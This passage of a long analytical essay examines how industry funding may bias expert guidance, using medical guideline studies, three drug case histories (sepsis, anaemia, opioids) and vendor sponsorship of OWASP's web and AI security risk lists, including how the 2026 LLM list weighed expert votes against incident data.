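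Another error probably lowers the estimates. Eleven of the studies relied only on ties that authors had disclosed, so some documents classed as having no conflicts must have had conflicted authors, which would shrink the measured gap. Nobody knows which error is larger.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes from 15 years of FDA meetings. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in that company's favour as members with no ties. Odds are yes votes divided by no votes, so if untied members split 50 to 50, this means about 60 percent in favour. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds, or about 83 percent in favour on the same assumption. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed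 no clear difference from untied members, with an odds ratio of 1.16.

If experts who work with industry simply liked new drugs more, those with many clients should lean the same way, and they didn't clearly do so. But the estimates of 1.49 and 1.16 are imprecise enough that chance could explain the gap. The advisory-board result is more striking, but it could also arise because a company presumably invites people who already like its drug to join its board.

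Stelfox and colleagues counted how many of 18 recommended procedures for managing conflicts each organisation had adopted. For each extra procedure, guidelines contained about 9 percent fewer positive recommendations of patented products and 32 percent more negative ones. Stricter rules may have caused this difference, or organisations that are cautious about new drugs may also be more likely to adopt strict rules.

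Research on prescribing gives better evidence of causation than research on guidelines, because prescriptions are dated and far more numerous. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (2021). In 30 of them, every analysis found that doctors who received payments prescribed more of the payer's drugs, or more expensive or branded ones. The other six had mixed results. Nine studies checked the timing and found evidence of a link over time, and 25 found larger differences in prescribing when payments were larger or more frequent. The reviewers conclude that this suggests a causal relationship, although 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias.

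In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025) dealt with selection more directly. Academic medical centres' conflict-of-interest policies had side effects that reached some doctors more than others, so payments to those doctors varied for reasons that plausibly had nothing to do with their opinion of a drug. Using this variation for one class of heart drugs, the economists found that payments affected some doctors' prescribing more than others', and that companies targeted the doctors who responded most. If companies choose guideline authors in the same way, they select for susceptibility to payments as well as for agreement, so it is a weak defence to say that they only hire people who already agree.

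Only random assignment can rule out selection effects, and the clearest example with working experts comes from the courts. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie and colleagues recruited 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous sex offenders were. Lawyers normally pick experts they expect to help them, so the researchers staged the hiring and assigned experts to sides at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how each expert met an actor playing either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, received $400, and heard hints of more paid work. All the experts then scored the same four case files.

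Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert scored higher than about 80 percent of the defence experts if the scores follow a bell curve. The gap was wider on the more subjective of the two scoring tools. Unlike the volunteers in Loewenstein's lawsuit experiments, the experts were trained professionals doing work close to their normal job.

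Unlike experts in a court case, guideline panel members aren't formally hired to help one side. But a real consulting relationship can last for years and pay far more than $400. The experiment shows that being hired can shift expert judgement without any selection, but not how much of the 1.26 comes from that shift.

Payment probably sways some experts, and companies probably also choose experts who are already sympathetic. These two problems call for different remedies. If payment changes opinions, ending it some time before the panel meets should help. If companies mostly find people who already agree with them, those people will hold the same view after the contract ends, so the guideline's sponsor has to consider the range of opinions on the panel as well as its members' financial ties.

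### A favourable recommendation may be right

Even if money makes panels more favourable, it may not make their recommendations worse. Suppose panels without ties recommend 50 of 100 new drugs, panels with ties recommend 63, and later trials show that 60 deserved a recommendation. The panels with ties came closer to the right number, but their 63 could include 58 good drugs and 5 bad ones, or 40 good and 23 bad. The studies in the 2020 review counted favourable recommendations, so their results don't distinguish between these cases.

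Joseph Golec and James Cooper made a rare attempt to measure the accuracy of FDA advisory committees' votes, described in Gaffney (2015), *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. They reasoned that investors see nearly the same information as a committee, so a biased vote should surprise the stock market. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42 percent of the approvals that surprised investors. They also compared the committees with the FDA itself, and by that standard the conflicted committees don't look lenient. Where members' conflicts favoured the drug, committees backed 80 percent of drugs and the FDA approved 90 percent. Where there were no conflicts, committees backed 69 percent and the FDA approved 71 percent.

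Neither measure is very good, though. Investors who know about a committee's ties can expect a biased vote, so it won't surprise them. The FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, so its decision is not an independent check. Gaffney adds that the comparison used overall approval rates, so the committees and the agency may have approved different drugs, and that nobody followed the drugs to see which later proved unsafe.

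*Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, the version of the 2020 review published by the international research network Cochrane, advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts. This is sensible for someone choosing between two otherwise similar guidelines, who loses little and avoids a possible bias. It would be poor advice if the guideline without conflicts had missed half the relevant trials.

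### What a better study would look like

The easiest improvement would be to compare guidelines that address the same question and use similar methods. Nejstgaard and colleagues recommend this, but warn that such pairs may be hard to find. Two of the 21 studies they reviewed each compared a single pair, including one on the psoriasis drug efalizumab, and in both pairs only the guideline with conflicts of interest favoured the treatment. Comparing many more pairs would account for differences between drugs, but would not show whether the experts held their opinions before they received the money.

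Researchers could adapt Murrie's experiment for that. They would recruit specialists, record their views on a class of drugs, and then randomly assign each specialist a paid advisory role with the maker of a drug in that class, a competitor or a public agency. Everyone would receive the same file of early trials of the drug and write a recommendation, first alone and then on a panel. The file would use a false name for a real drug, which the researchers would choose because large later trials had settled whether it worked.

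If companies only pick people who already agree with them, the randomly assigned groups should make similar recommendations. If payment sways judgement, the maker's advisers should be more favourable than the agency's, and the competitor's advisers perhaps less so. The later trials would show whether the extra recommendations were mistakes. The panel stage would show whether one paid member can change the views of colleagues who have no ties, which matters for any rule that allows a minority of members to have conflicts.

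In such a study, a staged contract couldn't reproduce a ten-year relationship with a company, and specialists might recognise the drug. The study also wouldn't test Rosenbaum's claim that working with industry makes experts more knowledgeable, because people learn little from a few weeks in a paid role. To test that claim, researchers would have to give the same disguised files to real guideline authors with and without long-standing ties, and count how often each group turned out to be right.

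## Three medical guidelines shaped by drug companies

Single cases sometimes show how a company's money could influence a particular recommendation, which averages across many guidelines don't. Three well-documented cases concern a drug for sepsis, drugs for anaemia in kidney disease, and opioid painkillers. The company's part is clearest in the first case and most disputed in the last. Critics investigated all three because something seemed wrong, so the cases illustrate how influence can work but not how common it is.

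### Sepsis: Eli Lilly pays for a campaign

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. In 2006 the Sun Journal reported about 750,000 US cases a year, nearly a third of them fatal. Eli Lilly's Xigris, which cost about $6,800 per treatment, was the only drug that targeted sepsis directly.

The FDA approved Xigris in 2001, mainly on the strength of one large trial. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, a study of the drug's use in Britain under its generic name, reports that deaths within 28 days were 6.1 percentage points lower with Xigris than with a placebo, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 10.4 points. But the trial's organisers had changed both the protocol and the bank of cells that produced the drug partway through. They had also stopped the trial early because the results looked good, which raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. Only the sickest patients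 seemed to benefit, and the drug appeared to cause serious bleeding. The FDA's advisers split 10 to 10, and the agency limited its approval to patients at high risk of death and asked for more trials.

Sales fell far short of forecasts. Lilly then hired a public relations firm, Belsito and Company, according to *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (Eichacker and Natanson, 2008). One part of the firm's programme was a message that the drug's price was forcing doctors to ration it, according to Robert Danner, an infectious-disease expert at the US National Institutes of Health, in KPBS's *Report Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (2006). Lilly also gave $1.8 million to a task force on the ethics of rationing in intensive care, as Sheldon Rampton reported for the website PR Watch.

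Another part was the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which two societies of intensive care doctors and a sepsis forum launched in 2002. According to The Hospitalist, it aimed to cut deaths from severe sepsis by 25 percent in five years. Experts from 11 organisations then wrote a guideline, which appeared in March 2004. Lilly paid more than 90 percent of the cost of the launch and the guideline, and many of the participants had ties to the company. Vincent, a member of the campaign's steering committee, had published an incomplete statement of interests with an article on sepsis. The corrected version, in *Correction* (Vincent, 2006), lists grants or fees from 14 companies, including Lilly.

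The guideline advised doctors to give Xigris to very ill patients at risk of dying, and gave the drug one of its highest ratings. Eichacker and Natanson blame this partly on a grading system that ignored how controversial a treatment was. A large randomised trial earned a high grade even if half the FDA's advisers doubted it.

In a third phase, again funded by Lilly, the campaign grouped selected recommendations into "bundles" that hospitals could use to measure their own performance. One bundle included Xigris. The campaign also approached the body that accredits US hospitals about putting the bundles into practice. If that had succeeded, doctors who didn't prescribe the drug because they distrusted it might have appeared to be giving poor care.

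Eichacker, Natanson and Danner made these events public in *Surviving sepsis*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2006. They wrote of "marketing strategies masquerading as evidence-based medicine", but accepted that many contributors to the campaign sincerely wanted to save lives. In a statement quoted by the trade magazine MM&M, Lilly replied that it did not believe it had any role in the guideline's content "beyond funding the initiative". It said the campaign worked independently and had discussed the funding openly. As an FDA adviser, Eichacker had previously voted against approving the drug.

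A later trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, found no evidence that Xigris reduced deaths. Lilly funded the trial, which enrolled almost 1,700 patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of the disease. Ranieri and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. After 28 days, 26.4 percent of the patients on Xigris had died, compared with 24.2 percent of those on a placebo. The relative risk was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.28. The interval excludes the first trial's relative risk of about 0.81, but it includes 1, so the trial did not show that Xigris increased deaths. Lilly had already withdrawn the drug worldwide in October 2011.

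The payments and the marketing plan are documented, but the claim that they changed the recommendation is an inference. Regulators in the United States and Europe had approved Xigris on the same evidence, so a panel without ties might have recommended it too. At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guideline, although the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not. A supplement that the campaign published eight months after the guideline is harder to defend because, according to Eichacker and Natanson, it left out new trial data that cast further doubt on the drug's benefit and confirmed the risk of bleeding.

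Lilly may have gained little from this. Sales of Xigris were $98 million in the first half of 2006, down 16 percent from a year earlier. The campaign continued, and its 2008 update had no corporate sponsor, according to *Surviving sepsis: going beyond the guidelines*.

### Anaemia: Amgen sponsors the guideline programme

A guideline can benefit a drug company without recommending its drug by name, if it sets a number that determines how much of the drug doctors use. Damaged kidneys make too little of the hormone that prompts the body to produce red blood cells, so many kidney patients have anaemia. Doctors measure anaemia by the amount of haemoglobin in the blood, in grams per decilitre (g/dL). Amgen's drugs Epogen and Aranesp replace the hormone, and doctors generally have to give more of them to reach a higher haemoglobin target.

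In the United States, the most influential hemoglobin target came from a guideline programme of the National Kidney Foundation, a nonprofit. In 2000 the programme recommended keeping patients' hemoglobin between 11 and 12 g/dL, and in 2006 it raised the upper limit to 13, according to the meta-analysis *Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia*.

Amgen sponsored the programme, according to *Guidelines in Whose Interest* (2006), a post on the doctors' blog Health Care Renewal. In the news report *Treatment of Anemia Questioned*, Daniel Coyne, a professor who criticised the guidelines, said most of the money for them came from industry through the foundation. *Treatment of Anemia Questioned* adds that the anaemia panel consisted of 15 kidney specialists and that its 2006 guideline encouraged more aggressive treatment than the FDA recommended. Some panel members also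 worked on company trials. Kai-Uwe Eckardt, one of the panel's two leaders, co-authored a trial sponsored by Roche, which made a competing drug.

A great deal of money depended on the haemoglobin target. Average haemoglobin among US dialysis patients rose from 10 to 12 g/dL between 1993 and 2004, according to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, which attributes the rise to the guidelines. Amgen's US sales of the two drugs reached $4.56 billion in 2005. Dialysis clinics profited too. DaVita, a for-profit chain, earned a quarter of its 2005 dialysis revenue from drugs of this kind, and its contract with Amgen included rebates.

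The evidence for the target was weak. According to a review described by Health Care Renewal, the 2000 recommendation was based on a few randomised trials, expert opinion and many industry-sponsored observational studies. The programme never published how much weight it gave to each. Observational studies are particularly likely to mislead here because patients whose haemoglobin rises easily are often healthier to begin with, so they may live longer even if the higher level does nothing for them.

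Two randomised trials published in November 2006 tested the higher haemoglobin levels. In the larger one, CHOIR, doctors aimed for 13.5 g/dL in one group of patients and 11.3 in the other. Singh and colleagues, who ran it, found that 125 of the 715 patients in the high group (17.5 percent) died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 of the 717 in the low group (13.5 percent). The smaller trial, CREATE, which Eckardt co-wrote, found no protection against heart disease at the higher level. *Treating anemia of chronic kidney disease in the primary care setting* says the two trials showed evidence of risk, and none of benefit, above 13 g/dL.

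The panel could argue in its defence that its range stopped at 13 g/dL and CHOIR's doctors were aiming higher. But many patients in the high group never reached their target, and the group's average was about 12.6 g/dL, within the range the panel had approved that same year.

*Epogen and Anemia* (Goldfarb, 2006) reports that within weeks the foundation had set up a group to reconsider the target. By August 2007 the recommended range was back to 11 to 12 g/dL, while an FDA advisory that year set it at 10 to 12. In January 2007, a kidney journal published Coyne's critique of industry's influence alongside a reply in which the panel's leaders defended their methods, *Appraisal of evidence and control of bias* (Van Wyck, Eckardt and colleagues, 2007). Their evidence review for the 2007 update suggested that keeping patients at or above 11 g/dL improved their quality of life without causing more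 harm. Even GeriPal accepts that some of the earlier rise may have helped patients.

Nobody has shown that Amgen's sponsorship caused the panel to raise the limit, and a panel under a sponsor's control would probably not have reversed itself within a year. Sponsored research may have mattered more than the panel's financial ties, because a panel with no industry money would still have had to rely largely on the same industry-sponsored studies until the two trials appeared. Industry paid for those trials as well.

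### Opioids: money at one remove

The World Health Organization (WHO) published two documents on pain relief that it later withdrew. The first, *Ensuring balance in national policies on controlled substances* (2011), asked governments to remove legal obstacles to medicines such as morphine. WHO estimated that 80 percent of the world's population had no access to morphine for pain, while the United States used 56 percent of the global supply. The second, from 2012, advised doctors on treating lasting pain in children with medical illnesses.

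The 2011 document contained a sentence that later caused much of the trouble. It said that if doctors followed established doses, "there is no need to fear accidental death or dependence". WHO supported this with a systematic review in which 0.43 percent of patients abused their opioids and 0.05 percent became dependent. But those figures covered only patients with no history of substance abuse, so they could not justify reassurance about patients in general. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse estimates that up to 29 percent of patients who receive opioids for chronic pain misuse them, according to WHYY's *UN health agency to remove controversial opioid guidelines* (2019). (Misuse is a broader category than dependence, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

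In May 2019 two members of the US House of Representatives, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, published a report accusing Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, of corrupting WHO. Purdue had pleaded guilty in 2007 to marketing OxyContin falsely. Clark and Rogers argued that both WHO documents repeated Purdue's marketing claims.

The European Union, a foundation in the Open Society network, the Dutch health ministry, a French government body and the International Association for the Study of Pain funded the 2011 document. No drug company appears among the funders, but The Guardian's *Purdue Pharma accused of ‘corrupting’ WHO to boost global opioid sales* (2019) reports that the association had taken money from several opioid makers, including Mundipharma, a network of companies owned by members of the family that owned Purdue.

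Some of the experts WHO consulted also had ties to the opioid industry. A research group at the University of Wisconsin wrote the 2000 version of the guidance and accepted more than $1.6 million from Purdue between 1999 and 2010, according to the report from Katherine Clark's office (2019). WHO then invited the group to help with the revision, as *Ensuring patient access* records, and the group's director attended the panel's meeting as an adviser. In 2007 WHO had surveyed experts on which pain guidelines it should write. Clark and Rogers object that it consulted organisations with opioid-industry funding and Kathleen Foley, a pain specialist in whose name Purdue had endowed a $1.5 million university chair.

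Three of the panel's seven members declared drug-company money, which in one case had gone to colleagues in the member's department. None declared any from Purdue, though Mundipharma was one of that department's funders. WHO printed the declarations in the document, called the industry ties "minor" and noted that the guidance did not recommend any product.

Clark and Rogers also relied on the similarity between WHO's advice and Purdue's plans. WHO had long advised doctors to treat pain first with ordinary painkillers, then with a weak opioid such as codeine, and then with a strong one such as morphine. The Washington Post's *Congressional report* (2019) quotes a 1996 Purdue plan to make OxyContin "the opioid to start with and stay with". In 2012 WHO dropped the weak opioid step for children and set no maximum dose for strong opioids. That would have suited Purdue, but there was also a medical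 reason to avoid codeine. The body has to convert it into morphine, and children do this at such different rates that the same dose can be useless for one and dangerous for another.

Purdue denied the accusations and said that it fully disclosed any potential conflicts. The palliative care groups named in the report responded more angrily in IDPC's *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance* (2019), insisting that the guidelines "were not commercially initiated, funded or influenced" and complaining that the two politicians' staff had never contacted them. The International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care (IAHPC) said in its *Message from the Chair and Executive Director* (2019) that it had spent years promoting cheap generic morphine over branded products. This makes it unlikely that the association was working for Purdue, though a company that sells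 branded opioids can also benefit when governments and doctors become less wary of opioids in general.

Lukas Radbruch, who chaired the 2011 panel, defends its consensus process as rigorous and denies any undue influence (Radbruch 2020). But Radbruch also recalls giving many company-sponsored lectures before cutting all ties with drug companies in 2010, and becoming more critical of company-funded research afterwards. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the earlier ties had some effect. Radbruch also remembers companies withdrawing invitations, perhaps because the lectures were too critical of their messages. If so, the companies were selecting agreeable speakers as well as influencing the ones they kept.

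WHO changed its explanation for the withdrawal within a week. WHO's *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019), dated 14 June, gives "an abundance of caution" about perceived conflicts of interest as the first reason and advice that no longer matched the science as the second. The version of 20 June, reprinted in *Retraction of WHO guidance on opioid use* (2020), gives new scientific evidence as the reason and adds that withdrawal will also deal with any conflicts. Neither version says that a company altered the text. WHO did contradict the sentence from 2011 by acknowledging that opioids carry risks of dependence, overdose and accidental death, and that certain factors can raise those risks even when doctors follow the guidelines.

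The palliative care groups feared that governments would respond to the withdrawal by tightening access for dying patients, and WHO did not replace the 2011 guidance until 2025. WHO paid for the new guideline itself, with support from Belgium (WHO, 2025). Radbruch, who had hoped to help redraft the old one, served as an outside reviewer, not a panel member.

### Which routes the evidence supports

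The cases suggest five ways in which a company could influence guidance. The evidence for them varies a good deal:

| Route | Sepsis | Anaemia | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for the guidance | Documented: Lilly covered over 90 percent | Documented: Amgen sponsored the programme | Indirect: one funder took opioid makers' money |
| Choosing the question | Inferred from the marketing plan | Not shown | Alleged: WHO consulted industry-funded groups on topics |
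| Supplying the experts | Documented ties | Documented for some members | Documented ties, which WHO judged minor |
| Supplying the evidence | Documented: a company trial | Documented: many sponsored studies | Not shown |
| Changing a recommendation | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred and disputed |

The last row is the weakest in every case. The critics relied on payments, timing and similarities between guidance and marketing, rather than on a draft that a company had edited. So Lilly may have been telling the truth when it denied any role in the guideline's content. But it had already helped bring about a guideline on the one disease its drug treated, paid for the work, and produced the main trial the panel had to judge.

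## AI security guidance funded by security vendors

In the sepsis and anaemia cases, companies paid for guidelines that doctors wrote. At OWASP, security vendors sponsor the Top 10 list of AI security risks, and some of their employees help write it. The best-documented dispute about such ties was in 2017, over an older OWASP list of risks to web applications.

### The 2017 dispute

Jeff Williams and Dave Wichers started the web list, first published in 2003. By 2017 it had become the standard way to classify many software flaws, according to the trade site TechBeacon, and makers of security tools used its categories to sort the flaws they found. Wichers still led the project, and Williams was chief technology officer of Contrast Security, a vendor he had co-founded.

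In April 2017 the project released a draft that added a new item, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection". Most items on the list described mistakes in an application's code, such as one that lets an attacker slip commands into its database, but A7 also required applications to detect, log and block attacks. Two kinds of product do this: web application firewalls, which filter traffic before it reaches the application, and runtime application self-protection (RASP), which works inside the application while it runs. Contrast sold RASP. TechBeacon warned that organisations would find A7 hard to satisfy without such third-party tools.

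*OWASP Top 10 2017* (Johansson, 2018), a set of slides for an OWASP meeting in Cambridge, lists the complaint that A7 and another new item amounted to "failure to buy a tool" and came from a vendor that both set the standard and sold that type of tool. The slide's heading acknowledges that some of the criticism was invalid. Other critics objected to mixing flaws with defences. A fire inspector may recommend sprinklers, but a missing sprinkler doesn't start a fire and would look odd next to frayed wiring in a list of hazards. Critics also complained that the project had little data to support A7.

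Waratek also sold RASP and admitted that it "could presumably benefit" from A7, but it wanted the item removed, partly because even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility. It argued that vendors should give a project data and insight, but that "no vendor should provide leadership if it appears to benefit them". This objection deserves some weight because Waratek was arguing against its own likely gain. However, Waratek competed with Contrast and could also have gained by looking more principled than its rival.

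Not everyone read A7 as a sales pitch. In the blog post *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* (2017), a practitioner called the idea behind A7 great and didn't think it required anyone to install a firewall or RASP. Almost every application already protects itself a little, for example by locking an account after too many wrong passwords.

Contrast published a reply by Williams, *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*. Williams argued that the list had always combined submitted data with experts' ideas about neglected problems. For example, experts had added one type of attack in 2007, before it was widely recognised, and a decade later plenty of data supported its place. Williams also argued that developers could meet A7 with free tools, that more than 20 vendors sold RASP, and that Contrast earned far more from older items on the list. Williams called it misguided to suspect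 any motive except "concern for the security of apps everywhere".

The 2007 precedent is a fair point, since a list based only on past attacks will always be late. The revenue argument is weaker. The older items would probably have stayed on the list anyway, so the conflict of interest depends on how much Contrast would have gained from adding A7. The existence of 20 RASP vendors shows that investors expected demand, and a place on a widely used list would have helped to create it.

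Williams was probably sincere. In another post on Contrast's blog, Williams predicted that "all software will be instrumented for security all of the time" and that it would defend itself automatically. Someone who believes that has good reason both to start a company like Contrast and to propose an item like A7. As with doctors who consult for drug companies, outsiders cannot tell whether the belief or the business came first, or whether the business made the belief harder to question.

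The staff member who oversaw OWASP's projects reviewed the complaints on OWASP's blog and wrote, "I have seen no violation of OWASP project policy or community norms". The staff member noted that the project had openly called for data, posted the data online and published the draft for comment before finishing it, and invited anyone who disagreed to file a specific complaint. These points answer the charge that Williams and Wichers broke the rules, but Waratek was asking for a different rule that would keep vendors out of leadership when they stood to benefit.

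OWASP (2017) removed the proposed A7 from the final list and replaced it with cross-site scripting, an old and well-documented flaw. The last item became "Insufficient Logging & Monitoring", which kept the part of the proposal about detecting attacks but dropped the demand to block them.

Open comment probably worked here because the problem was easy to see. A7 was a new item, it described what a known type of product does, and a founder of the list sold that type of product. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice if vendors' interests moved an established risk up two places.

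### Who pays for the AI list

OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme for its AI list in November 2024, alongside the 2025 edition. All 11 of the first sponsors sold security products or services. They ranged from start-ups such as Lakera and Prompt Security to Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest companies in the industry.

According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's sponsorship form, Gold sponsors pay between $22,500 and $35,000 a year and Silver sponsors between $7,500 and $15,000, depending on their size, with the lowest rates for start-ups. These are small sums by medical standards. Eleven sponsors at the highest Gold rate would bring in $385,000 a year, and no single one could threaten the project by leaving. Eli Lilly could have threatened the sepsis guideline that way, because it was paying over 90 percent of the cost. But even sponsors who compete with one another can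 share an interest, and nearly all of these do better if customers think AI security is urgent and requires spending.

In return, sponsors get publicity. Besides the logos and webinars, they also get badges for their own websites, access to the project's media partners and discounts on sponsoring events. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list and mentions that the company is a Gold sponsor. Fujitsu says it uses the project's work to develop its own products for scanning AI systems.

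The project also helps buyers find products. In March, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new edition of a guide that maps vendors and tools to each stage of building and running an AI system. In September it released an expanded directory of AI security products. A directory is useful to buyers and a listing is not a recommendation, but the same organisation ranks the risks, lists products that address them and takes money from some of the companies that make such products.

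The March announcement also named five former sponsors that larger companies had bought, including Lakera and Prompt Security. It presented the purchases as a sign of the project's role in "shaping the AI security market". This claim is promotional, and the buyers may not have cared about OWASP at all. But if the project does shape the market, a risk's place on the list is worth a good deal of money to some sponsors.

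### Who decides

Steve Wilson founded the AI list, still leads it and sits on the project's board. He is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which sells security software. Other contributors have different interests. Sandy Dunn, for example, who discussed the 2025 edition on ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, is a consultant and an adjunct professor at Boise State University.

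According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's governance page, the board and core team elect new board members, and the board appoints the core team. Both groups share the binding votes with the initiative leaders. Members earn board and core team positions by contributing over time. That seems a sensible way to run a volunteer project, but it favours people whose employers let them contribute during working hours, and a security vendor has more reason to allow this than a hospital or school that only uses AI.

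The project says that sponsorship has no effect on its governance. However, the board that approves its budget and represents it to sponsors also makes the final decision when members can't settle a dispute, including one over a contested entry. As safeguards, the project publishes its major decisions and requires anyone who proposes a new initiative to include a version that costs nothing, so a good idea doesn't have to wait for a sponsor.

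The governance and sponsorship pages contain no rules on conflicts of interest, such as a requirement that leaders declare their employers' interests or step aside when a decision affects a product their employer sells. A policy of the parent OWASP Foundation could still impose such duties. The rules of the Japanese oesophageal cancer guideline would have barred a panel member with a comparable tie from voting.

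OWASP has called the project "industry-neutral". It may well treat vendors equally, but a list can do that and still favour buying a filter. The 2017 draft favoured having protection such as RASP over spending the same money on fixing the code, though it did not favour Contrast over the 20 other RASP vendors.

### A vote checked against incidents

The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the latest edition of its list, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, on August 3, 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counted for 75 percent and the incidents for 25 percent. The security vendor ReversingLabs reports the same figures in its blog summary of the official document.

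Two of the list's leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), published a separate analysis, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which they stress is exploratory and not an official OWASP release. OWASP credits the list to hundreds of experts, but the analysis reports that only about 29 people answered the survey that supplied the vote. Both numbers can be right, since many people may have helped write the entries without answering the survey.

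The voters scored 20 candidate risks, and the project then compared their ranking with one based on incidents. The two differed most on these five:

| Risk | Rank by vote (90% interval) | Rank by incidents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1 to 2) | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false information in what an AI agent remembers) | 4 (2 to 7) | 16 (6 to 20) |
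| Exploiting the connections between AI systems and outside tools | 7 (5 to 9) | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9 to 16) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Using a language model as a weapon | 17 (13 to 20) | 8 (3 to 15) |

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the official document states that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on raw incidents alone, which agrees with the most striking of these results.

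The weights therefore matter a great deal. As a simplified example, take a weighted average of the two ranks. With 75 percent on the vote, prompt injection gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and misinformation gets 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25, so prompt injection is far ahead. With the weights reversed, the figures are 9.25 and 4.75, and misinformation overtakes it. The two would tie if the vote counted for about 45 percent. (The project blended scores and not ranks, so its own tipping point would be different.)

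The leaders favour the vote because the list is supposed to express a consensus, which they say one noisy year of data should not overturn. That is defensible, but giving the vote 75 percent of the weight is still a judgement by the people who run the list. Even with that weight, first place was close. Lambros and Wilson blended the vote with the incidents in two ways, and one put prompt injection first while the other put sensitive information disclosure first. They report the two as joint first, although the published list puts prompt injection first.

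### What a kappa of 0.20 means

Lambros and Wilson summarise the match between the two rankings with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each look at 100 risks and mark half of them as serious. If both were guessing, they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. Complete agreement gives 1, guessing gives 0, and a negative value means the reviewers agree less often than they would by guessing. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

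The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. In the example, this interval corresponds to agreement on between 42 and about 78 of the 100 risks. So the two rankings may be unrelated or may agree fairly well. The interval is wide partly because the comparison could use only 17 of the 20 risks. The 95% interval that medical studies normally report would be even wider.

Kappa also can't show which ranking is wrong. If the incident records are poor, even a perfect panel of experts would get a low score.

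The records do have serious problems. Three language models sorted the incidents into categories, and one person checked 1,200 of them. That person's first, independent label differed from the models' consensus 75 percent of the time, and the final label differed from it for 553 incidents. About 38 percent of the checked incidents belonged in none of the 20 categories, but the classifier used for the ranking put every incident into one. A statistical model was meant to correct for such errors. But nobody had measured how many cases of AI harm the classifier missed in 16 of the categories, so the model scaled up the numbers for those categories on the assumption that the classifier had found only about 1 percent of cases.

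Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust", because the list kept its order when four language models relabelled a sample of the incidents. But three of the four had done the original sorting, so only one was new. The tests changed how the incidents were sorted but not the voters or the weights, so they provide little evidence about the vote's reliability. All four were open-weight models from 2024 or 2025, so the tests don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would sort the incidents.

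### Why prompt injection's two ranks differ

A critic of vendor funding could see a repeat of the 2017 dispute. Vendors sell filters against prompt injection and sponsor the list, which ranks prompt injection first even though it ranks twelfth in the incident data. The low vote for misinformation also fits this interpretation, because security products against a chatbot's false statements are harder to sell.

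Vendor influence explains other results less well. The voters ranked memory poisoning fourth and attacks through connected tools seventh. Including them would have suited vendors that sell protection for AI agents, but the working group left both out of the published ten. The advice about prompt injection is also not what a company selling filters would want. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the document advises organisations to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do. Organisations can do much of this without spending money, though it makes the model less convenient to use.

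The guidance does suit other companies. AI developers would rather leave this work to their customers, and vendors of access controls can also benefit. In ReversingLabs' article, a vice president of FusionAuth, which sells software for logins and permissions, says that containing a fooled model is essentially a question of identity and authorisation. A founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says in the project's September announcement that the vote and the incidents match most clearly on excessive agency, meaning AI systems with more power to act than they need. Lambros and Wilson cite sensitive information disclosure as their example of a match. Each of these people may be right about the technology, but each drew attention to the part of the list closest to their employer's products.

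OWASP explains the gap by under-reporting. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", in the words of the official document. This is plausible, and the same thing happens with diseases that vaccination keeps rare. The trouble is that the argument protects the ranking from any result. Many incidents would have shown that prompt injection deserved first place, and few incidents show that defenders are working hard. It also sits a little awkwardly with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. (Both could be true if the defences that work are outside the model.)

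Companies could use their own logs to test whether good defences explain the low number of successful attacks. If they do, the logs should contain many blocked attempts, and poorly defended systems should suffer more successful attacks than well-defended ones.

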